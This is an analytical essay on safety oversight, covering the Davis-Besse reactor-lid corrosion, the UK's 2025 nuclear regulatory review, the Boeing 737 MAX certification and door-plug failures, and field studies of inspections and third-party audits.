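Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station in Ohio. In 2001, engineers at other American plants found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, the reactor could lose its cooling water. That August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down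 earlier but did not issue it, and the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February.

Risk estimates figured in that decision. The added risk of waiting is the yearly frequency of an accident multiplied by the length of the delay, so a short delay makes almost any estimate look small. Suppose that analysts put the frequency of core damage from a broken nozzle at 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Waiting 47 days, from the end of December to 16 February, would add

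4 × 10⁻⁵ × 47/365 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶.

By the NRC's present scale, that would be a White finding.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding in the pressure. The risk estimates had considered whether a cracked nozzle would break off, but not whether the lid was corroding. If an unexamined hazard makes accidents a hundred times more frequent than estimated, the calculated risk of delaying an inspection is a hundred times too low, even if the arithmetic is correct.

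The lining held, and the plant released no radiation. The case is still good evidence against relying on a risk estimate to postpone the inspection that could correct it. It is weaker evidence against hazard-focused oversight as a whole, because the NRC had correctly identified the lid as a priority and the inspection it demanded led to the discovery of the corrosion. The operator had also given the NRC inaccurate accounts of its earlier inspections, and the agency's inspector general found that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay. The Reactor Oversight Process, then less than two years old, had given no warning of the corrosion.

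### The UK Nuclear Regulatory Review

In 2025, Britain's prime minister asked John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to review nuclear regulation. No accident had prompted the request. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) describes his task as finding ways to build nuclear projects more effectively without compromising safety. His evidence therefore concerns cost and delay more than harm.

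The review, published in November 2025, made 47 recommendations. The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform* reports that Fingleton blamed "a mindset that favours process over outcome". Projects had commissioned special designs for items as simple as bolts instead of buying standard ones, and the results were expensive and hard to maintain. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's account, reposted in nuclear-news' *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), the central finding was that the system had more process than the risks warranted. Safety cases had grown longer and more complex, and regulators sometimes duplicated each other's work.

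Safety cases grew longer even though the regulator's own guide warned inspectors about bulky ones. One likely reason is that a company gains little by leaving a page out. If an inspector later asks about the missing material, the project may be delayed by months, while including an unnecessary page takes only the time needed to write it.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the review credited Britain's nuclear sector with an excellent safety record and expert, independent regulators. It said that it did not intend to weaken safety, and predicted that simpler processes would improve it by directing resources to where they would matter most. The good record came from the system that the review wants to change, so it cannot show how much of the paperwork was unnecessary.

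Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that regulators mostly welcomed the review, saying that "urgent change is needed". Mike Finnerty, the chief nuclear inspector, was more cautious about Recommendation 5, which calls for a "safety case reset" to remove needless complexity. He told S&P Global that it was less definite than some others and would require both regulators and industry to change how they think. The Nuclear Industry Association also supported the review, though its members stand to gain from cheaper and faster approvals.

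The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and published its plan in March 2026. It expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation will be the interim lead among six regulatory bodies until Parliament can create a single commission, and the government will merge the separate regulator for military nuclear safety into the Office. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that in September the Office and the Environment Agency told ministers what they had changed or would change to speed up licensing.

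The Office for Nuclear Regulation has also issued a policy on "relevant good practice", the established standards and methods that inspectors use as benchmarks. The policy says that the law does not prescribe these practices and that inspectors should use them to inform their judgement. This matters because a goal-setting system can become prescriptive if companies believe inspectors will reject anything unfamiliar.

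Some critics think the government is moving too slowly. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, according to *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. Without them, inspectors and companies will find it harder to agree on how much analysis a small risk deserves.

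The chief nuclear inspector's annual report, published on 8 October 2026, described the industry as safe and secure but its performance as variable. It found safety shortfalls at the Sellafield site, and the regulator kept the Hartlepool power station under significantly enhanced regulatory attention, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). The report also said that Sizewell B needed to improve its periodic safety review, the regular reassessment of whether a plant's safety case still holds.

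## What the Boeing 737 MAX cases showed about aircraft certification

Airliners have an exceptionally good safety record. In the five years before 2019, they had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and American airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA commissioned it after two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

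### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, and early tests showed that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was high. If this angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

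The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. Pilots could stop or reverse the nose-down movement with switches on their control wheels. If the sensor still showed a steep angle, however, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

On both accident flights the left sensor read too high, by about 20 degrees compared with the right one on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. After the Lion Air crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement but only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

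### The severity rating and the pilots

Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate by mistake. In its functional hazard assessment, it rated this as "major" in normal flight, two classes below catastrophic. FAA guidance allows a major failure to happen up to ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how Boeing reached the rating. The NTSB found that Boeing had relied on four assumptions about pilots, all consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The table compares these assumptions with what happened on the two accident flights and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew met the same fault and landed safely.

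| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots will readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls | Several alerts sounded or appeared at once, and neither accident crew immediately began the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |
| Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level |
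| Pilots will immediately adjust the stabiliser to remove the extra force | The Ethiopian captain only partly reversed the first movement |
| Trained crews will follow the procedure they have memorised | The earlier Lion Air crew cut power to the stabiliser, restored it, and cut it again when the problem returned |

Boeing's pilots had tested the hazard in a simulator, but the test moved the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause that movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline pilots therefore had to work out which of several alarms mattered most, a task the simulator pilots did not face because they had only one problem to recognise. The NTSB's chairman described this as a gap between the assumptions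 behind the certification and what the crews faced.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, one to recognise the fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which a pilot could easily overcome. On the Lion Air flight the first movement lasted ten seconds, enough for about 2.7 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no study that supported the four seconds. The figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the three-second part went back decades, to a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

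That the earlier Lion Air crew survived shows that pilots could cope. They had help, since a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised the problem, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Three flights are too few to show how often an ordinary crew would succeed, but the rating needed crews to succeed almost every time. Suppose that MCAS activated by mistake once in 10⁵ hours, the limit for a major failure, and that one crew in ten lost control. The rate of crashes would be

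10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail.

Boeing gave mistaken activation in less common flight conditions a stricter rating, "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. The safety assessment met this limit by multiplying the chance of the failure by a 10⁻³ chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, so a system that failed as often as once in 10⁴ hours could pass. The Joint Authorities team objected that the 10⁻³ figure was meant to help choose flight tests, not for this calculation.

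### A change after the analysis

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests it found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when approaching a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to cover this. Air pushes less strongly on a slow aircraft's tail, so the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect. The Joint Authorities team's chairman wrote that MCAS had gone from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

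Boeing did not update its safety assessment when the software requirements changed. The assessment covered Revision C, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version after C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment therefore did not need updating.

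In the NTSB's slightly different account, Boeing's pilots tried the changed function in a simulator and concluded that the hazard rating should stay the same. Both accounts could be true if the pilots' check never led to a revision of the formal analysis. But repeating the simulator exercise could not have corrected the rating if it left out the same alarms again.

In a separate analysis, Boeing looked at combinations of failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it examined only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings, and not the more likely failure of one sensor alone. Boeing already rated the worst case as catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not make the rating worse, and nobody updated the analysis. Boeing also reasoned that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser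 to its proper position each time.

### How MCAS escaped closer scrutiny

In May 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to minutes that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, they worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that adjusts the stabiliser as the aircraft's speed changes. They consulted a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA, who agreed.

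Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had disclosed the function to regulators by name over many years and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not concealed MCAS's existence from regulators, but criticised how Boeing had described it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA's engineers had not reviewed it in detail. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the minutes are Boeing's own record, and the inspector general reached his finding separately from the committee.

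Boeing's engineers treated MCAS as familiar partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker. The Joint Authorities team thought the two versions differed enough to make MCAS novel. EASA considers novelty when deciding how closely to involve itself, but the team could not tell how anyone chose which items to bring to the FAA's attention.

The FAA initially let Boeing's own approved staff accept about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans, and delegated more as the work went on. It first kept the safety documents covering MCAS for its own staff, but later delegated those too. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45, a ratio of 33 to one. This resembles the worst figures Downer reported for the early 1990s. Of the 45, 24 were engineers, who covered all of Boeing's airliner programmes, with about two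 technical staff for each.

The team accepted delegation, which most aviation authorities use, but was troubled by the conditions under which Boeing's approved staff worked. It found signs of undue pressure on them, and procedures that required them to try to resolve a problem inside the company before taking it to the FAA's experts. It believed that the FAA would probably have demanded a safer design if its own engineers had examined MCAS properly. However, the team made this judgement after two crashes, when everyone knew where to look, and engineers with two colleagues per programme might still have missed the problem.

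### Extensive documents and a mistaken ranking

The certification produced many long documents. Many were revisions of papers Boeing had written for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, but the assumptions about pilots stayed in internal Boeing papers. The summary arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design. The Joint Authorities team thought the FAA's focus on many small details left it less opportunity to consider the aircraft as a whole.

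The regulations encouraged this because they limited the FAA's review of a new version of an old aircraft to what had changed and what the changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensor fell outside that review because Boeing had kept it from the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect it. But a false reading that once only confused the crew could now make MCAS move the tail. The team recommended that regulators also examine unchanged parts that affect a change.

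The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which regulations applied, though it questioned whether the aircraft met several requirements. Its chairman wrote that complying with every applicable regulation does not necessarily ensure safety, because regulations cannot cover every way complex systems may interact. The House committee likewise argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed.

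Boeing carried out a functional hazard assessment but rated the failure as major, which was too low and allowed a design that one bad sensor could defeat. Under a catastrophic rating, the rule against single failures would have forbidden that design. Boeing engineers appeared to the team to be using the assessments to record a finished design, when they should have been using them to find hazards and design them out.

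A good document check might have helped. An auditor who compared the safety assessment with the finished software would have noticed that the assessment covered Revision C, while the software was Revision E. Boeing had an explanation for the difference, so the auditor would still have needed someone who understood flight controls to judge it.

### What a deeper review found

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add information about false sensor readings to the emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The procedure still depended on pilots recognising the fault and responding in time. The Ethiopian crew appear to have cut power to the stabiliser as the procedure required, but by then it was already pushing the nose down. With the power off, pilots have to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, which becomes harder the faster the aircraft flies and the further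 the stabiliser has moved. The flight data suggest that the crew restored the power shortly before the crash, and MCAS activated again.

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, and this time it delegated none of the findings about the changes to MCAS. The FAA (2020) describes three main changes to the software. MCAS would compare the readings from both sensors, activate only once for each steep-angle event, and stop moving the stabiliser before the pilots lost the ability to raise the nose. Boeing also revised eight emergency procedures and proposed more training.

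Boeing and the FAA then analysed the system as a whole and found that an extremely unlikely failure of the flight control computers could also falsely command the stabiliser to move. A safe landing would then depend on how quickly the pilots reacted. Boeing added monitors that detect and stop the false command. This is good evidence that an integrated hazard analysis can find dangers that separate reviews miss, although the FAA was reporting on its own work and knew by then which part of the aircraft to suspect.

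The review took more than 60,000 hours of FAA time. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 24 engineers in the agency's Boeing office would have needed about 15 months to do it, working on nothing else. The FAA could not examine every function on every aircraft this thoroughly, so it would still have to choose which ones to examine closely, and that choice would depend on someone rating the dangers correctly.

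The NTSB made seven recommendations, which focused on that rating. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alarm that might accompany a fault before assuming that pilots would respond correctly, and it asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already concluded in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

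### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an emergency exit the airline does not need. Nobody died, but the cabin lost pressure rapidly. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets beside it, and nobody had made the required record of this. Without a record, nothing prompted an inspector to check that the bolts were back.

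This failure had little to do with how engineers rated hazards during certification, because the design was sound if workers assembled it correctly. An audit of only the existing paperwork would not have found much wrong either, since the missing record left no incomplete entry to notice. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing the work on the factory floor with the records, but that is closer to an inspection than an audit.

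Whitaker (2024), then head of the FAA, told a Senate subcommittee how the agency had responded. It grounded the affected aircraft the next day and had airlines inspect each one. These inspections revealed unacceptable problems in Boeing's quality system. The FAA capped production of the 737 MAX, increased its audits, and added inspections at critical points in production. It also put more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems and had them talk directly to workers.

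He had been more critical of his own agency in June, when he told another Senate committee that before the accident it had been too hands-off, focusing too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. That is why the FAA changed its methods, but more inspectors might not have caught the missing bolts. Workers opened and closed the plug once, on one aircraft, so an inspector would have had to be there at the right time or choose that aircraft to check.

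### The reforms and their state in 2026

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and it limits the FAA's power to delegate findings on critical features before its own staff have checked the assumptions about human behaviour. These provisions would have made it harder for Boeing to keep its assumption of a four-second pilot response in internal documents. But they still rely on manufacturers to recognise which information is critical, and Boeing did not regard MCAS as new.

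In April 2024, the FAA issued a rule requiring Boeing to have a safety management system, a regular process for identifying hazards and managing risks. Another rule, issued that August, revised the requirements for system safety assessments. It made the treatment of severity and probability consistent across aircraft systems and tightened the requirements for faults that stay hidden until something else goes wrong. An advisory group had recommended changes to the main regulation in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to hurry, complaining that the delay let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance".

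Better rules for each severity class would not by themselves have prevented the MCAS error, because Boeing had put the failure in the wrong class.

The system-safety rule will also take years to affect new aircraft. Manufacturers normally have to meet the regulations in force when they apply for certification, and a major programme takes about five years. If a manufacturer applied when the rule took effect in September 2024, its aircraft would be certified in about 2029. As of 2026, there is no service record by which to judge the rule.

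The factory measures took effect sooner. Boeing gave the FAA an improvement plan in May 2024 and agreed to report performance indicators, with limits that trigger corrective action. Whitaker promised to keep the extra inspectors in place for the foreseeable future. In autumn 2025, the FAA began to relax its restrictions, letting Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for its own aircraft and raising the cap on 737 MAX production from 38 to 42 a month.

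These indicators may reveal a decline in quality before an accident does. But they come from Boeing's own production system, so FAA inspectors need to check that the figures match the work. An indicator that counted recorded removals, for example, would have missed the door plug, because its removal was not recorded.

### Downer's objection

Downer makes a more basic criticism. He argues that certification tests and calculations cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that regulators ask for. In his view, the safety credited to certification analysis comes largely from experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and reuse what has worked. Airlines fly these designs for millions of hours, investigators study the failures, and engineers correct the causes.

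Much of the MAX story fits this argument. The danger came from a new function in an old aircraft, and it appeared within two years of the first passenger flight. The design had passed certification analysis before the crashes exposed the mistake. The argument also agrees with Rushby's account of software, in which confidence that testing cannot provide has to come from flying experience.

However, the MAX was itself a product of slow design change. It was the thirteenth model of the 737, and this long history made it easier to treat MCAS as a small addition. The angle-of-attack sensor had been in service for years, but almost entirely on aircraft where a false reading could not trigger MCAS. Similarly, refuelling equipment was added to the Nimrod, an aircraft that people trusted because it had flown for 30 years. Experience with an old design is a good guide only to the parts and connections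 that have stayed the same, and identifying those requires analysing the new design.

The size of the fleet also limits what a service record can show. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log 15 million hours annually. By the 3/r rule used earlier for software testing, two years without a catastrophic failure would support a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, but supporting 10⁻⁹ would take 200 years. Experience can therefore show fairly soon that a popular airliner is safe overall, but it cannot show that each catastrophic failure is as rare as the guidance requires. Boeing and the FAA discovered the computer failure by analysis, and service experience could not have been relied on to reveal it in time to prevent an accident.

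Downer could reply that passengers care about the overall crash rate, which is very low, and that nobody needs to prove anything more. That is a fair answer for a mature aircraft, but it is less reassuring for a new one, whose safety record has to come from flights carrying passengers. The FAA and Boeing linked MCAS to the Lion Air crash within weeks, yet the aircraft kept flying, and a second one crashed before they had fixed the software.

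Nobody can cleanly separate the two explanations, because every modern airliner has been certified and nearly all of them build on earlier designs. To measure what certification adds, researchers would need similar aircraft that had not gone through it. The evidence from the MAX supports Downer's claim that analysis alone cannot establish safety at these levels. It does not justify doing less analysis, because the mistake was failing to analyse how an old sensor would affect a new function. The door plug shows a different limit, since a panel with missing bolts can come off despite a proven design and a careful hazard assessment.

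## What field studies of inspections and audits have measured

Unlike public inquiries, experiments can show how much harm a method of oversight prevents. They are possible where harm is common and an agency is willing to choose at random which sites to inspect. The best ones deal with factory pollution and workplace injuries.

### Random inspections against inspectors' own choices

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants. They compared these plants with a group inspected at the usual rate. The regulator's staff normally chose which plants to visit, but the researchers required them to assign the extra inspections at random.

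Doubling the inspections increased compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose, so the researchers suspected poor targeting. But the experiment had both added inspections and removed the staff's discretion over them. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues modeled a regulator that has a rough idea of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities.

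In the model, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The simulations suggested that inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. However, the regulator had poor information about the plants, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

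An example with invented figures shows how poor information can still be so useful. Suppose that one plant in ten is an extreme violator, and that inspections reduce pollution only at those plants. A hundred random inspections will reach about ten of them. If staff instead guess which plants are violators and are right 30 times in a hundred, their inspections will reduce pollution at about three times as many plants, even though 70 of the guesses are wrong.

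This is the best experimental evidence for letting a regulator concentrate on the worst dangers, but the threefold gain comes from a simulation and depends on the model. The evidence also comes from a single regulator with a lot of freedom. Greenstone, Harish and colleagues (2022), in *The Solvable Challenge of Air Pollution in India*, point out that India's environmental laws give regulators wide discretion. Gujarat's inspectors could also identify dirty plants by measuring their emissions, but nobody can measure a platform's chance of exploding that way.

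### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

The same researchers had earlier tested a system in which private auditors measured each plant's pollution and reported it to the Gujarat regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. One group of plants kept this arrangement. For the other group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund, and sent people to repeat some of their measurements.

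Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new arrangement, they reported more truthfully and falsely showed far fewer plants as complying. The plants then polluted less.

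An official who checked only that each report was complete and showed a figure under the limit would have approved many false reports. The researchers discovered the false reporting by taking their own measurements. The trial changed several things at once, so its results do not establish whether the choice of auditor, the source of the money or the repeated measurements mattered most.

The result is relevant to delegation in aviation, where the manufacturer also usually pays the people who check its work, though it does not show that those people are dishonest. The Gujarat auditors became more honest when somebody might repeat their measurements, but that safeguard is harder to apply to an engineer's judgement. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions in an afternoon, while checking Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds would have required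 new simulator trials.

### Random inspections and workplace injuries

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which created a natural experiment. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. The study examined how each group changed over time, according to the Department of Labor's summary.

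Levine (2012) told a committee of the House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison group. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. Costs may have fallen further than injuries because inspections prevented a larger share of the serious injuries. But a few expensive claims can also substantially change the total cost, so the cost figure is less reliable than the injury figure.

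The study compares inspection with no inspection. It is good evidence that an inspection can make a workplace safer, but it doesn't show whether inspectors should read records or examine machines during the visit.

A later study examined which workplaces inspectors should visit. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, is responsible for about 8 million workplaces. Even with help from state agencies, it can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes an OSHA programme that focused on workplaces outside construction with injury rates about two to four times the national average. OSHA allocated some of the programme's inspections at random.

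Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries, or 9 per cent, over the next five years. Without an inspection, a workplace in the programme would therefore have had about 27 serious injuries in that time (2.4 / 0.09).

They then used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have, and how many an inspection there would prevent. The two predictions can rank workplaces differently. Suppose that a foundry will have 40 serious injuries and an inspection would prevent 5 per cent of them, while a warehouse will have 25 and an inspection would prevent 16 per cent. Inspecting the warehouse would prevent four injuries and inspecting the foundry only two, although the foundry is more dangerous.

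Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the sites where an inspection would help most. Choosing the sites with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. The second result is encouraging for hazard-focused oversight, because a regulator can more easily estimate how dangerous a site is than how much a visit would improve it.

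*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an article by the three researchers in The Regulatory Review, urged OSHA to adopt the method. But the gain is calculated from past data, not measured by sending inspectors to the sites the method would have chosen. It also depends on injury rates that employers report, and some employers might stop reporting accurately if they knew that reporting fewer injuries made an inspection less likely. The appendix by Johnson and colleagues examines the accuracy of the reported rates, the effect of workplaces dropping out of the sample, and whether the results apply to workplaces outside the randomised group.

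### From programme reviews to specific questions

OSHA changed how it inspects refineries and chemical plants in a way that is more relevant to the choice between checking documents and checking hazards. Since 1992, its process safety management standard has required plants with large quantities of highly dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards, write operating procedures and maintain their equipment, among other duties. OSHA originally planned to enforce the standard by reviewing a plant's whole programme. These reviews took so much staff time that inspectors did very few, according to OSHA's *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017).

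In 2007, OSHA began a programme for refineries in which inspectors worked through lists of specific questions. OSHA eventually inspected every refinery under federal jurisdiction, except those in a scheme that exempts selected employers from planned inspections. Each inspection took about 1,000 hours, compared with 25 for an average OSHA visit. OSHA therefore designed a shorter inspection for other chemical plants, which it piloted in 2009 and extended nationwide in 2011. Inspectors asked a few questions about one or more selected units of the plant. OSHA keeps these questions secret and changes them periodically, so a company cannot prepare for them and neglect everything else.

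The averages below come from Marshall's (2012) slides, *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs*. Marshall coordinated this work at the agency. A citation is a formal notice that a company has broken a rule.

| Inspections under the process safety standard | Citations per inspection | Penalties per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Programme reviews and others before 2007 | 2.3 | $2,950 |
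| Refinery programme | 11.2 | $76,800 |
| Chemical plant programme | 8.4 | $31,600 |

These figures do not come from an experiment, and OSHA also trained its inspectors better and visited different plants, for different reasons. Accidents, complaints or referrals prompted 73 per cent of the early inspections, whereas OSHA planned almost all the refinery inspections in advance. The average for chemical plants leaves out inspections that produced no citations, which raises it. More citations also do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. OSHA's 2017 directive lists several fatal refinery accidents since 2010, including a heat exchanger rupture that killed seven workers, although nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without the inspections.

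According to the consultancy Primatech, OSHA had learned from its inspections that a company could have an extensive written programme and still not carry it out properly. For each question, inspectors therefore compared the documents with what workers said in interviews and with conditions in the plant. EHS Today's *10 Things Chemical Plant Operators Need to Know* describes the same emphasis on practice over the quality of the written programme. The head of the FAA drew a similar lesson about its audits of Boeing in 2024.

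The new method still used a checklist. Marshall concluded that the lists helped inspectors find hazards and also led them to many problems that were not listed. A fixed list can therefore work well for hazard-focused oversight if its questions concern the controls that prevent a disaster and inspectors check the answers in the plant.

### What the findings led companies to change

Marshall's slides give 1,017 citations from the refinery programme under the parts of the process safety standard. Some of the most common specific ones were these:

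| What the company had failed to do | Citations | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct deficiencies in equipment | 63 | 6% |
| Act on the findings of its own hazard analysis | 52 | 5% |
| Write maintenance procedures | 38 | 4% |
| Keep complete and correct piping diagrams | 37 | 4% |

Many of the dangerous problems were already recorded in the companies' own files. At one refinery, 23 findings from a 1996 hazard analysis were still unresolved. Marshall wrote that many of the outstanding recommendations would have cost little to carry out.

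Some citations for paperwork also involve a physical danger. One company had set a pressure-relief device to open at 540 pounds per square inch on equipment rated for 480. Inspectors cited the company for failing to document that the equipment followed good engineering practice, but correcting only the document would have left the equipment unprotected between 480 and 540.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) studied whether the corrective actions that followed companies' own safety audits changed documents or physical hazards. Other researchers cite their work, among several studies, for the conclusion that generic audit criteria can produce corrective actions that miss the actual problem. If an auditor found that crews often tested for gas too late, for example, the company could close the finding by adding a signature box to the test form or by installing a permanent gas detector. A company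 that usually chose the signature box would fit Power's account of auditing as ritual.

The share of actions that change documents is a rough measure, because some documents matter a great deal for safety. The refinery inspectors found operating procedures that did not explain when to carry out an emergency shutdown. Rewriting one of those procedures could save more lives than repairing a handrail.

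*Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare* (Lea, 2025) reviewed earlier research and found that the recommendations hospitals make after patients come to harm tended to focus on the behaviour of individuals instead of underlying weaknesses in the system. The researchers whose work it covered did not agree on how to judge whether a recommendation was effective. The review is about investigations after harm, so it is only indirect evidence about audits, but it suggests that finding a problem often does not lead to a good remedy.

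### Comparisons of whole regimes

It is much harder to measure whether a country that requires safety cases is safer than one that doesn't. In a 2003 report for the Health and Safety Executive, the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the benefits and drawbacks of the British regime. Wilkinson, who criticised Leveson for making too little use of this review, quotes passages in which Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identify and control hazards. Writing a safety case was the first time some companies had thought about their operations in such a structured way.

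Vectra found that views on whether the regime improved safety culture were more mixed, though positive overall. Some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review's title refers to "perceived" benefits, and its evidence is largely the opinions of people in the industry. These people could judge whether they had learned about their hazards, but not whether the regime had prevented a disaster.

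The Health and Safety Executive also funded an attempt to compare two ways of checking offshore equipment. Britain once required installations to have a certificate of fitness, but later replaced certification with a system called verification. The researchers wanted to estimate the costs and benefits of the change by asking what would have happened if certification had continued. They could not get enough cost data or separate the effects of verification from those of other changes, so they interviewed people in the industry instead.

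After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the US Chemical Safety Board proposed adopting safety cases in the United States. *Regulatory approaches* (2017) tested the idea with offshore data from the United States, which did not use safety cases, and from Britain, Norway and Australia, which did. The available figures on major incidents, spills and deaths did not show that either system was better. In several of the accidents reviewed, companies had correctly identified the hazards but then operated badly.

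*Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, which reviews the American, British and Norwegian regimes, is more sceptical. It finds theoretical support for making companies manage their own risks, but concludes that the limited data cast doubt on whether this works better than detailed rules.

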